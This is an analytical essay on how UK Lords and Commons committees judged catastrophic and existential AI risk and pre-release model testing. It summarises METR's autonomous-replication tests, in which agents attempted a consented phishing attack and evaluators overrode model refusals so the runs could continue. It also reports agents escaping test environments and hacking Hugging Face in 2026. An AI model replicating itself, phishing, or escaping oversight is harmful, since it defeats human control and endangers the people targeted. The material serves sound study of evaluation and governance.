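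Kinniment, Sato and colleagues did that research at METR, an independent testing organisation, and reported it in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They wanted to know whether an agent could survive and spread on its own, which would require it to earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan failed.

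The researchers tested indirectly whether an agent could spread by itself. They chose 12 tasks that they believed were easier than this, and reasoned that an agent able to spread by itself should manage most or all of them. Widespread failure would then be fairly good evidence that an agent lacked the ability. The researchers built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and recorded 48 runs, one for each agent on each task.

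Each of the four agents had 12 tasks, and together they completed 9 of the 48. All four found a password in a set of files, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

The agents often made sensible plans and then got stuck. One took more than a hundred steps trying to steal the login details of a Harvard student, who had agreed to be the target. It researched a different person with the same name, made a very unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and ended up in a loop while trying to sign up for web hosting. Another agent had to make sure its own software would restart after a failure, but it issued a command that would have shut the agent down if the real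 software had been running on that machine.

When a model refused a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to continue, so safety training does not explain these failures. In the phishing attempt, the overseer did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate and adapt on their own, and thought it highly unlikely that casual users of those models could get close without fine-tuning. But they warned that the tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models, or about the same models with better software or further training. One small piece of evidence for this was that the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, even though OpenAI's training in between was meant to make it more helpful and less harmful, not better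 at acting on its own.

The committee represented this study better than the other two, because it reported both the negative result and the warning. The study was still a poor fit for a paragraph about destructive cyber tools. None of the 12 tasks required an agent to find or exploit a software flaw, and the researchers did not test the snowballing self-improvement that the committee described, but only discussed it as a possibility. The finding is also now of purely historical interest, because by the summer of 2026 agents had escaped test environments and hacked a real company.

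### Forecasts and a rumour

The committee begins the same paragraph by predicting that the next generation of models, along with more fine-tuning, might be capable of much more advanced malicious activity. It cites a November 2023 online forum post about Q*, a rumoured breakthrough at OpenAI. The post collected news reports and social media guesses about a system that could reportedly do school-level mathematics, and quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who disputed part of the story. It contained no experiment and did not discuss cyberattacks.

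The prediction was reasonable and has since proved correct. The committee could have supported it with the agent study's explanation of why larger models and fine-tuning might produce more capable agents. Its footnote instead led to a rumour, and a sceptical reader who checked it might have concluded that the warning had no better basis.

In another footnote, the committee noted the government's assessment that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. The assessment came from *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a companion to the discussion paper. On the annex's scale, "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 percent chance, so the assessment was less reassuring than it sounds. It also covered only about the next 18 months, while the committee was trying to look three years ahead.

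Officials drew the annex partly from intelligence assessments and did not cite individual studies, so outsiders could not check how they reached their conclusions. They expected that the need for physical supplies would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks. That expectation supports the committee's caution about biological and chemical weapons much more directly than ChemCrow does, though officials also thought some obstacles were falling.

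The government's papers and the academic studies were not fully independent of each other. The discussion paper cites the METR study as evidence of what agents could do, and Paul Christiano, a co-author of the study, was on the paper's panel of outside reviewers. John McDermid and Irene Solaiman were also on the panel, and they gave evidence to the Lords two weeks after the paper came out. The UK government (2023) said the paper did not represent its policy. A reader who saw the paper and the METR study in the committee's footnotes might have counted them as separate evidence about agents, although both relied on the same 48 runs.

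The committee cited no experiment for its paragraph on critical infrastructure or for its view that catastrophes were less likely within three years. The infrastructure paragraph cites a paper on intelligence analysis, an article on military planning and official security guidance, so it is best read as a scenario. The footnote on catastrophes lists answers from witnesses and written evidence from the Royal Academy of Engineering, the science department, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The committee's main forecast therefore relied on expert opinion, some of it from companies that built the models.

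### The 15 percent figure

Elsewhere in the chapter, the committee reported Lyric Jain's claim that model safeguards blocked only 15 percent of disinformation-related prompts. Because the report is about large language models, most readers would assume he meant chatbots.

Jain was probably describing a test of image generators. His company, Logically, announced in *New Research Reveals Scale of Threat Posed by AI-generated Images* that Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had accepted more than 85% of prompts for evidence to support false claims. One prompt, which all three accepted, was for a realistic picture of a man stuffing ballots into a box in Arizona. The Next Web (2023) covered the test on 28 July, less than eight weeks before Jain appeared at the Lords. He may have meant another test, but the numbers and dates fit well.

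If this was the test, the figure is weak evidence about chatbots, which have different safeguards. It is also weak evidence about how useful the output would be, since Logically itself found that most of the images were of poor quality. Averaging across three tools can also hide important differences. Midjourney produced the best images, which would make it the most attractive tool to a propagandist, but it also had the strictest moderation.

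The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, later tried 40 prompts about the US presidential election on four image generators and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. That is about half of Logically's figure, but it does not show that safeguards had improved, because the two groups used different prompts and different measures. Logically counted the prompts that the tools accepted, while the Center counted how often the tools produced disinformation.

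## How the Lords graded catastrophic and existential risk

The Communications and Digital Committee cited experiments that showed little about catastrophic risk, but it still had to advise ministers on how seriously to take that risk. It used an official scale to grade how much harm language models might do, then judged how likely the worst outcomes were. It did not define its terms for likelihood, so some of its main conclusions are hard to check.

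### A scale for emergencies

The Communications and Digital Committee took its five-level scale from the National Risk Register, the public version of an internal assessment that helps the government plan for emergencies such as floods and terrorist attacks.

| Level | Economic cost | Deaths | Casualties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Millions of pounds | Up to 8 | Up to 17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
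| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The committee noted that the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 affected 30 percent of NHS trusts and cost £92 million. On cost alone, that is a limited event, just short of moderate. The catastrophic level begins at £10 billion, more than a hundred times the cost of WannaCry.

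Cost alone probably understates the severity of an attack on hospitals. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that officials score each risk from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including disruption to essential services and public outrage, and combine the results into one score. The committee used only the three measures in the table and described its grading as approximate.

This simplification makes it hard to grade harms that people don't usually count in deaths or pounds. The committee graded the near-term security risks of cyberattacks, terrorism, synthetic child sexual abuse material and disinformation together as minor to moderate. Its worst case for disinformation was interference that undermined confidence in a national election and led to a long dispute over the result. Readers can't tell from the table whether that would be minor, moderate or much worse.

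The scale can also understate harm that builds up over many small events. The committee cited figures showing that terrorism killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021. A single attack that killed 93 people would rank as moderate, but if each person had died in a separate attack, every attack would rank as minor.

The committee was also inconsistent about what counts as a catastrophe. It defined one in its summary as more than 1,000 UK deaths *and* tens of billions of pounds in damage, but in paragraph 130 as more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties *and/or* more than £10 billion in damage. A cyberattack that cost £20 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe under paragraph 130 but not under the summary. So would a chemical release that killed 1,500 people and cost £2 billion. The committee probably meant "and/or", since one of its own scenarios was a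 failure of the power or water supply, which could be extremely expensive without killing 1,000 people. The "and/or" definition covers more events, so a reader who relies on the summary will underestimate how much the committee was ruling out.

### The committee's judgements

The committee expected the main risk from language models over the next three years to be that they would make existing crimes easier and cheaper. It asked whether the government was expanding its defences against these crimes. The government listed its current programmes and declined to give details of any expansion.

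The committee concluded that catastrophes were unlikely within three years, but it did not rule them out, because nobody knew what the next generation of models could do and open models were spreading. It was particularly concerned about how cheaply people could adapt open models. Some took six hours and a few hundred dollars to train on rented computers. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked on the forum 4chan, users reportedly took two weeks to turn it into chatbots that produced hate speech.

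The committee put existential risk, a threat to human life across the globe, in a separate category outside the table. It illustrated the scale with estimates of 2 billion to 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war between superpowers, and more than 7 billion from a biological event that caused extinction. In its basic scenario, governments and companies hand important systems to extremely capable AI to gain an advantage, and people then lose control of it.

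The Lords committee judged that existential harm was almost certain not to happen within three years and highly likely not to happen within a decade. In its summary, it called wider concerns about existential risk exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities.

The committee cited only opinion as evidence for these judgements. It quoted Phil Blunsom, who saw no strong existential risk, and Stuart Russell, who was less sure. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute thought existing capabilities differed meaningfully from those an existential threat would require. The committee also mentioned surveys in which some industry respondents gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2035.

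The committee cited METR's agent experiments only in its discussion of destructive cyber tools. They were also relevant to loss of control, because an agent that can copy itself is much harder to switch off. The agents' failures were the best test evidence the committee had that loss of control was not imminent.

### What "highly likely" means

UK intelligence analysts use a standard vocabulary, the probability yardstick, so that readers interpret each phrase the same way. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives a range for each term. A "remote chance" is up to about 5 percent, "highly unlikely" is about 10 to 20 percent, and "unlikely" is about 25 to 35 percent. A "realistic possibility" is 40 to 50 percent. "Likely" begins at about 55 percent, "highly likely" at 80 and "almost certain" at 95.

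The committee used four of these phrases but did not define them or cite the yardstick in its chapters on future trends and risk. The drafters may well have had the yardstick in mind, since the National Risk Register uses it for malicious risks. If so, their judgements translate as follows.

| The committee's judgement | Chance of the harm on the yardstick |
| --- | --- |
| Catastrophe "not likely" within three years | No exact match; 25–35 percent if this meant "unlikely" |
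| Existential harm "almost certain" not to occur within three years | Up to about 5 percent |
| Existential harm "highly likely" not to occur within a decade | About 10–20 percent |
| "Remote chance" of existential harm, with no period given | Up to about 5 percent |

The last two rows come from the same sentence of the report, and they conflict. If existential harm is 80 to 90 percent likely not to occur within a decade, there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will, which is well above a remote chance. The conflict is worse if "remote chance" means the chance that it ever happens, because something can't be less likely to happen eventually than within ten years. The judgements are consistent only if "remote chance" refers to the next three years.

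The risk register uses its own version of the yardstick, in which "highly unlikely" covers 5 to 25 percent, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. On that version, the two judgements overlap only at 5 percent.

It matters a great deal which figure the committee meant. A steady risk of 10 to 20 percent over a decade comes to about 5 to 11 percent over five years, the period for which the register assesses accidents and natural hazards. The Cabinet Office gives its highest likelihood score to chances above 25 percent and its second-highest to chances of 5 to 25 percent, so this risk would get the second-highest score. With billions of lives at stake, it would be the most alarming entry in the register, and it would make no sense to call people's concern exaggerated.

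The committee more likely had a lower figure in mind. If human-level AI has only a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2035, as in the surveys the committee mentioned, a disaster that requires such AI must be less likely than that. But the committee did not make this argument, and readers can't tell from its wording whether it put the ten-year risk at 1 percent or 20 percent.

Its forecast about catastrophe is even vaguer, because "not likely" is not on the yardstick and could mean a 1 percent chance or a 30 percent chance. A 30 percent chance would get the register's top likelihood score.

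### Forecasting without warning indicators

The committee accepted Dame Angela McLean's evidence that catastrophic risk had no warning indicators, and called this an "intelligence blind spot". It still made a forecast for the next three years.

An event can be judged unlikely even if no one could detect it in advance. A geologist can say that Britain is unlikely to have a devastating earthquake in the next three years because centuries of records show how rare they are. Catastrophes on the committee's scale are also rare. Over eighteen years, terrorism in England and Wales had killed less than a tenth of the number in the committee's threshold. If the chance of a catastrophic attack in any three years were 1 percent without AI, language models would have to raise it 25-fold, to 25 percent, before an intelligence analyst would rate the attack as high as "unlikely".

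But the argument from rarity works only if the future resembles the past. The committee thought there was a realistic possibility (a 40 to 50 percent chance on the yardstick) of unexpected, game-changing leaps in what models could do. Without warning indicators, it could not say which leaps would make a catastrophe more likely, or by how much.

Intelligence analysts handle this problem by giving a confidence rating as well as a probability. The UK government says the rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The committee had little good information about a subject that was changing quickly. "Unlikely, with low confidence" would have been more informative than "not likely" but "cannot be ruled out", a description that fits most disasters. The government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also ask analysts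 to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change their level of uncertainty. The committee had no such indicators, so it asked the AI Safety Institute to identify some.

The best argument for the committee's view is that three years was not long to overcome all the obstacles on any one route to catastrophe. In 2023, agents got stuck on simple tasks. Someone with a chatbot's advice on pathogens would still have needed materials, skill and probably a good laboratory. Models were too unreliable for anyone to put them in charge of a power grid. Even with the obstacles gone, an attacker would have had to succeed, or a system to fail, on a huge scale within the same three years. The committee also recommended precautions that would be worth having even if its forecast was wrong.

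Critics could accept all of this and still object to the word "exaggerated", because how much concern a risk deserves depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. A 1 percent chance of 7 billion deaths equals 70 million deaths on average. The committee wanted immediate work on catastrophes that might kill a thousand people, though it considered such catastrophes not likely. For existential risk, it asked only that the government monitor all eventualities, and it did not explain why a much larger harm deserved less preparation.

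The critics' case is stronger on existential risk than on catastrophe. The committee's prediction of three years without a catastrophe depended only on AI not overcoming many practical obstacles very quickly, and the committee had some experimental evidence for this. It could not dismiss concerns about existential risk without knowing roughly how far AI would advance in a decade or more. None of its witnesses knew that, and the surveys it cited disagreed.

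### Mandatory tests without a broad AI law

The committee first asked that the AI Safety Institute publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of "engineering pathways" to catastrophe, along with warning indicators. This would supply the step-by-step account that McLean had said was missing. For a biological attack, it might list the steps from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, and identify those where a lack of expertise usually stops people. Evaluators could then test whether models help with those steps. The committee also wanted the institute to develop ways to track open models after release, and to review when it was safe to publish a model's code, weights and training data.

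It also called for mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Developers would have to share the results with the government. The government would have clearly defined powers to make developers comply with safety recommendations, suspend a release, recall a model, or order websites to take it down if there was a credible threat to public safety.

The Communications and Digital Committee thought it would be naïve to rely on voluntary agreements for long. The recent turmoil over OpenAI's governance had shown that the people who made promises to the government could suddenly lose their jobs. The government also had no testing agreements with Chinese firms. Viscount Camrose had suggested that a company that released a dangerous model might have broken some existing rule, but the committee could find no regulator with powers designed for the problem.

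The committee was less clear about which models should face the tests. It considered selecting them by size, computing power, cost, general capability or specific dangerous abilities, and concluded that capability was probably the best measure and the hardest to apply. A regulator can look up how much computing power a developer used before anybody tests the model. But it takes testing to find out whether a model is capable enough to require testing, so a workable scheme would probably need a cruder first filter. The committee suggested a combination of measures that could change with the technology, and left the details and the pass mark to the institute.

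The committee asked for these powers but opposed extensive primary legislation aimed solely at large language models. It thought the technology was too new, the uncertainties too high and the risk of stifling innovation too great. Its inquiry did not cover wider AI laws.

Witnesses had given the committee arguments for and against regulating early. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, wanted to start early and not give developers a "free pass", and pointed out that governments had managed to regulate medicines and airlines. Arnav Joshi, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, noted that the EU had started work on its AI law in 2019 and that it would not take effect until around 2025. A law that takes that long could be out of date by the time it applies. Rachel Coldicutt of the consultancy Careful Industries thought that moving quickly could produce bad rules, but that waiting would let harmful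 business models become entrenched. She preferred stronger direction from the government and measures to prevent harm.

The committee illustrated the dilemma with two examples from the history of cars. The Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone carrying a red flag to walk in front of a vehicle, which was too cautious. Seatbelts dated from 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983.

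The committee opposed a large new law but also asked for powers that the government did not have. These positions are in some tension, because ministers could hardly have forced a company to withdraw a model without an Act of Parliament. They are consistent if the committee wanted a short law covering a few powerful models, but it didn't say this clearly, and the government was able to agree with the committee's caution about legislation without promising the powers.

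### The government's reply

The *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* came out on 2 May 2024, three months after the report. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, had signed the covering letter on 17 April. The government gave a single answer to all 14 of the committee's conclusions and recommendations on risk.

Donelan (2024) wrote that the government took catastrophic risks very seriously. A new team in her department, the Central AI Risk Function, was running an AI risk register and working with the Cabinet Office to make it consistent with the national security assessment. This met part of one recommendation. The committee had also asked the government to publish the register, which she did not promise to do. She defined catastrophic risk as "widespread and extreme impacts" and gave no figures for deaths or cost.

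She did not directly answer the request for pathways to catastrophe and warning indicators. Instead, she wrote that the AI Safety Institute, which had recruited 30 technical experts, was building the ability to evaluate models for misuse, loss of control and societal harms. She added that Yoshua Bengio's international report would summarise the science. Evaluations can help produce warning indicators, but only after someone decides which results should cause alarm.

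On mandatory testing, Donelan agreed that voluntary measures would not be enough forever. She expected that every country would eventually need binding rules for developers of the most capable models, once governments understood the risks better. She also agreed that it was too early for a law aimed only at language models. She did not commit to powers of suspension or recall, but promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of the year.

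Stowell (2024) replied on the day the response came out. She welcomed the government's work on safety tests for high-risk models, and noted that the response showed more common ground than the government's first comment to the media, that it did "not accept" the committee's findings. She devoted most of her letter to copyright, competition, regulatory capture and university funding, and did not press Donelan on warning indicators or recall powers. The committee had called the lack of indicators an urgent problem three months earlier, so the letter was an obvious opportunity to point out that the government had not answered this concern.

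In her next letter, dated 16 May, Donelan wrote that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine government regulation. She added that before legislating, the government would have to consider whether new rules would unduly harm innovation and competition. Her party lost the general election seven weeks later, so Labour ministers became responsible for the update she had promised.

### The debate of November 2024

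Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, more than nine months after its publication. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell thought the committee's overall assessment still looked sound. She now asked for better early warning indicators, particularly as AI agents were becoming more autonomous. But she thought the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities, and she wanted safety tests to apply only to the largest and riskiest models.

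Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who had not been on the committee, criticised its reasoning most directly. He quoted its statement that there was "no cause for panic" over the missing indicators and said it had not reassured him. He was more worried about losing control of AI than about misuse. He had discussed existential risk with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google to warn about AI. When he asked for the good news, Hinton replied that it was "a good time to be 76". Strasburger also pointed out that the committee had given existential risk seven of its report's 259 paragraphs.

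Strasburger pointed out that people insure their homes against fire although most homes never burn down, and that they can at least rebuild afterwards. He thought an irreversible disaster justified substantial precautions even at a very low probability. This counters the committee's suggestion that a remote risk was mainly a distraction, though it does not settle how extensive those precautions should be. Lord Knight of Weymouth, who joined the committee after it had finished the report, also thought that catastrophe was not imminent but that the risk needed a regulatory response.

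Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, who sat on the committee during the inquiry, recalled that its specialist adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, had urged members at the outset to recognise the negatives but focus on the positive. Griffiths had disagreed. His account suggests that the report's optimism was partly a decision about emphasis, made before members had heard most of the evidence.

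Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied for the government and promised binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models, and a legal basis for the AI Safety Institute. On mandatory safety testing, however, he said the voluntary model was "the correct one", because it had made large companies want to bring their models to the institute. Earlier in the debate, Baroness Healy had said that the planned law would make companies' existing agreements binding. Vallance may therefore have meant that companies would have to keep their promises to cooperate, but would not have to pass a test. The committee had wanted powers to suspend or recall models, which he did not offer.

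Answering Strasburger, Vallance quoted the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who considered fears of a threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", and then Hinton, who took the opposite view. He presented Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a voice of balance. The three scientists' opinions gave peers no better grounds for judging the risk than the committee had in 2023. Vallance could have cited test results, since the institute had published its evaluation of an Anthropic model that week, but he mentioned the evaluation only as a sign of progress in testing.

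Two years later, AISI still had no legal power to make a company share a model. In January 2026, in an exchange on Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister told peers that existing regulators would regulate AI, informed by AISI's findings. The committee had considered a similar arrangement inadequate.

### The forecast so far

The committee's three-year forecast runs until February 2027. By early December 2026, no known attack or accident involving a language model had killed a thousand people in the UK or cost the country £10 billion. The forecast therefore looks very likely to be right on either definition of catastrophe.

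The committee deserves only modest credit for this, because "not likely" was an easy forecast to get right. The country would have had a 70 percent chance of getting through the three years without a catastrophe even if the true risk had been 30 percent, and a 98 percent chance if it had been 2 percent. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence for the lower estimate, since it was just 1.4 times as likely under that estimate as under the higher one.

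The committee was also right that sudden leaps in capability were possible. Its scenario of agents carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks had partly come true by the summer of 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in caused nothing like catastrophic harm, which is reassuring because it suggests that greater capability does not necessarily lead to disaster. But one of the obstacles the committee's forecast relied on had largely gone before the forecast period ended, so the same forecast for the next three years would need different reasons.

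The prediction that near-term harms would be minor to moderate is harder to check. Fraud, malware and propaganda existed long before language models, so an investigator would have to work out how much of the damage would have happened anyway.

The committee's judgement that existential harm would almost certainly not occur within three years has held too, and its ten-year judgement runs until 2034. The committee had also hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as people came to understand the technology, but concern did not decline. In a debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted a warning by the head of MI5 about future autonomous systems that might "evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, a peer quoted AISI's December 2025 warning that unintended AI behaviour could, in the worst case, lead to a catastrophic and irreversible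 loss of control (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Both warnings described what could happen but gave no probability. The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers, also calls the likelihood and impact of losing control uncertain. Parliament therefore still had no better estimate than the committee's, but the government's own security and testing bodies now took seriously a possibility that the committee had described as a distraction.

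## The Commons inquiry and access to unreleased models, 2022 to 2025

The Commons inquiry into AI opened on 20 October 2022, nine months before the Lords inquiry and about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It ended on 28 May 2024, just before Parliament dissolved for a general election. Greg Clark, a Conservative former cabinet minister, chaired the committee. It covered many more subjects than the Lords did, including hospitals, schools, copyright and jobs, and gathered even less evidence from model tests. But it did ask whether companies were keeping their promise to let the government test new models before release, which became an urgent question only after the Lords had reported.

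### Twelve challenges, with existential risk last

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 31 August 2023, twelve days before the first Lords hearing. The committee had by then questioned 24 people and received more than 100 written submissions. The report listed twelve challenges that any system for governing AI would have to meet. Six concerned the effects of AI on people and their work: bias, privacy, misrepresentation (such as faked videos of politicians), copyright, liability for harm, and jobs. Others concerned the industry, such as who could get enough data and computing power, and whether developers should publish their code. Another was the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can fully explain why some models give a particular answer. International coordination came eleventh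 and existential risk twelfth.

The committee worded the twelfth challenge cautiously. It wrote that some people thought AI was a major threat to human life, and that if this was possible, governance had to protect national security. It then discussed extinction, biological weapons and military doctrine over six paragraphs.

The committee took its most alarming evidence from what two men close to the government had said in the press. Ian Hogarth had written in the Financial Times about "God-like AI" that might make humanity obsolete or destroy it, two months before ministers put him in charge of their taskforce. Matt Clifford, an investor who advised the government on AI, had said in an interview that within two years models could be dangerous enough to kill many people, though not all. The two years ended in June 2025 without any known attack of that kind, but Clifford's forecast was about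 what models would be able to do, and testing it would have required evaluating the models.

Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, told the committee that warnings of extinction could come true, and suggested modelling prevention on the international controls on nuclear weapons. His colleague Michael Cohen compared advanced AI to a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone if anyone pressed it. He said no country would race to reach the button if every country understood this. But countries and companies disagree about whether advanced AI would be that dangerous, and tests that all of them trusted would be one of the few ways to settle the question.

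For the opposite view, the committee quoted Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, who complained that talk of human-level AI drew attention away from every other discussion. It also quoted a magazine editor's suggestion that if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is. The government's white paper of March 2023 had called existential risk "high impact but low probability".

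None of this was test evidence. In its passage on open source, the committee cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which describes the company's safety tests, but used it to explain why OpenAI kept the model's design secret. The closest the committee came to its own evaluation was asking ChatGPT for a 100-word introduction, which it printed as the opening paragraph. It thought the result showed that AI could not yet perfectly replace the usual way of doing things.

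The committee also concluded that people should not think of AI as creating sentient machines "capable of self-improvement and independent decisions", because humans instruct a model and then use what it produces. This was a fair description of a chatbot in 2023 but a poor one of agents, which METR was already testing.

In its interim report, the committee mainly called for a small AI bill in that November's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws for the coming session. The white paper had proposed a legal duty on existing regulators to have regard to five principles, such as safety and fairness, and the committee thought this alone justified a bill. Such a bill would have done little for the testing of frontier models. A new duty on the medicines regulator, for example, would not have given the government a right to examine OpenAI's models before release.

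### What nine companies promised at Bletchley

The King's Speech of 7 November contained no AI bill. The next day, while peers were asking John McDermid and others about compulsory testing, MPs questioned Clifford and Emran Mian, who had helped organise the Bletchley summit. Clifford had been the Prime Minister's representative there and was about to return to his investment firm. Mian was the science department's director general for digital technologies.

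In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) from that day, Clifford explains why the government wanted to test models before release. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then tested it for six months, mostly with its own staff. He called this responsible but saw two problems with relying on it. He said companies lacked the necessary national security knowledge, a point Donelan had already raised with the Lords. He also said OpenAI had been able to take its time because it had no significant rival, but with its next model, every month of testing would be a month without customers.

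Nine companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had already made safety promises to the White House. The other two were the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. Clifford expected the new models in 2024, with 10 to 100 times the investment that went into GPT-4, and said that not even their creators could predict what they would be able to do.

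When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked about access, he told her that the companies' agreement was not a law and that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

The agreement also left limits on what testers would see. Clifford's principle was that they needed at least the access the public would get. If a company planned to offer a model as a chatbot, the government would test the chatbot. If customers could retrain the model, testers had to be able to retrain it too, and they had to test an open model in full. The government was not yet asking for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It was still negotiating detailed contracts with the three leading labs, which had promised access that summer. One term was "logging-free access", to keep the testers' questions out of a future version of the model.

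Access to the public version of a model is a sensible minimum, but testers with only that can miss a dangerous ability. If a chatbot refuses to discuss nerve agents, testers learn something about its safeguards but little about what the model could do without them. This matters because someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards.

No Chinese company took part. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked whether China had objected to the testing agreement. Clifford said that the government had always planned to hold that session with like-minded countries only, and that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China. His second point is a reasonable argument about chatbots, but it does not work for open models, which people can download in any country.

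MPs heard about one government test, whereas Hogarth, Dame Angela McLean and Viscount Camrose described none to the Lords. Clifford described a demonstration at the summit in which the AI Safety Institute varied the hints about social class in what a user told a model. The model gave less ambitious advice when the hints suggested that the user was working class. Clifford did not name the model or say how large the effect was. Mian admitted that much of the work the institute presented at the summit had not been peer reviewed. When Butler asked for copies of the presentations, he said he would come back to her.

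Nobody asked what would happen if a model failed a test. The government had partly answered this six days earlier in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which the committee later quoted. The institute would not designate any system as "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one. A developer could therefore learn that its model had given testers serious help with a biological weapon and still release it without breaking any term that Clifford described.

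The institute had just said that it would not declare models safe, which fits badly with the benefits that witnesses expected from testing. Clifford hoped that testing would lead to common standards for calling a model safe. Mian said that small businesses would not necessarily have to check a model for each new contract, "because they know that it has been done through the public sector", but those businesses could hardly rely on the institute's testing if it did not say whether a model was safe.

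Clark devoted much of the session to existing regulators. He asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, and Mian did not have an answer. Clark thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if no regulator's powers needed changing after such rapid progress in AI. Tracey Crouch, another Conservative, said she found some witnesses' accounts of the potential harms frightening and had heard little to reassure her. These concerns were legitimate, but discussing them left less time for questions about the testing agreement.

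### Michelle Donelan's evidence

Donelan confirmed to the committee on 13 December that there would be no AI bill that session (*Oral evidence*, 2023). She thought legislation should wait until governments understood the risks better, as she later told the Lords. She also argued that there was no time, because a law took about a year to pass and the next models were due within six months.

That was a good reason not to rely on legislation alone, but a weaker reason to delay it. A bill introduced that month could have become law by the end of 2024, too late for the first new models but in time for later ones. Clark asked how a one-clause bill on regulators' duties could stifle innovation. Donelan replied that it would be peculiar to legislate on that point alone.

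Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked whether the safety tests announced at the summit had begun. Donelan said the institute had evaluated some earlier models, but the next generation was not ready for evaluation. She gave no results but offered the committee a private demonstration in the new year. MPs did not ask her what would happen if a model failed a test.

Graham Stringer, another Labour MP, passed on a worry he had heard at Harvard, that a small number of very clever libertarians with little regard for democracy controlled the technology companies. Donelan rejected this, pointing out that the companies had signed the testing agreement and published their safety policies. Clark answered with a line from Mandy Rice-Davies, a witness in the 1960s Profumo scandal: they would say that, wouldn't they? He was worried that large companies would welcome rules that kept out rivals, but his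 remark applied equally well to testing, because the companies had promised access to their next models and had not yet had to provide it.

Sarah Munby also told Long Bailey more about Hogarth's investments than Hogarth had told the Lords. She said he had agreed to sell all his holdings in the taskforce's field at their value on the day of his appointment, so that he could not profit from the work. The department would not normally publish the details. Long Bailey said that MPs just had to take Munby's word for it, and Munby replied that this was how the process usually worked.

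### The dispute over access

In April 2024 it was still unclear which companies had let the institute test a model before release. MPs questioned Donelan about this in the Commons on 17 April, and she did not confirm that any model had been tested this way. Two days later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute early access, to its Gemini model. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reportedly not yet given it access to their unreleased models.

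The concern in the inquiry's final report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), came from this article. The committee printed its report about five weeks after the article appeared, and the latest hearing it cited was Donelan's in December. The report included no reply from Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The committee called the claims "suggestions" and added "if true", but without questioning the companies it could not tell whether they had refused, were still negotiating contracts, or had nothing ready to test.

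The difference matters because the companies had promised testing before release. A company that has not yet shared an unfinished model would break that promise only by releasing the model untested. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April, the day before the Politico article. If the article was right about Meta, the institute probably had no chance to test Llama 3 before its release. Because Llama 3 was an open model, testing it afterwards would have been too late.

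Even if the institute had not tested Llama 3 before its release, Meta might not have broken the agreement. The companies had agreed to tests for extreme risks in their next generation of models, but Clifford had not given MPs a rule for deciding which models qualified, so Meta could have argued that Llama 3 was not powerful enough. The committee mentioned the release of Llama 3 in its passage on open source but did not ask whether the institute had tested the model.

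### The final report

The committee concluded that some models might never be explainable, and that regulators should therefore prioritise testing their outputs. McDermid had told the Lords that testing could never be sufficient for a system that nobody could analyse. On his view, the committee was asking too much of tests. If he was wrong, testers' access to the models was even more important.

With an election coming, the committee asked the next government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It wanted ministers to say in advance what would trigger a new law, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether AI had met those criteria. This would have given test results a definite use. If ministers had chosen a score on a cyberattack test as a trigger, for example, they would have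 had to explain themselves when a model reached that score.

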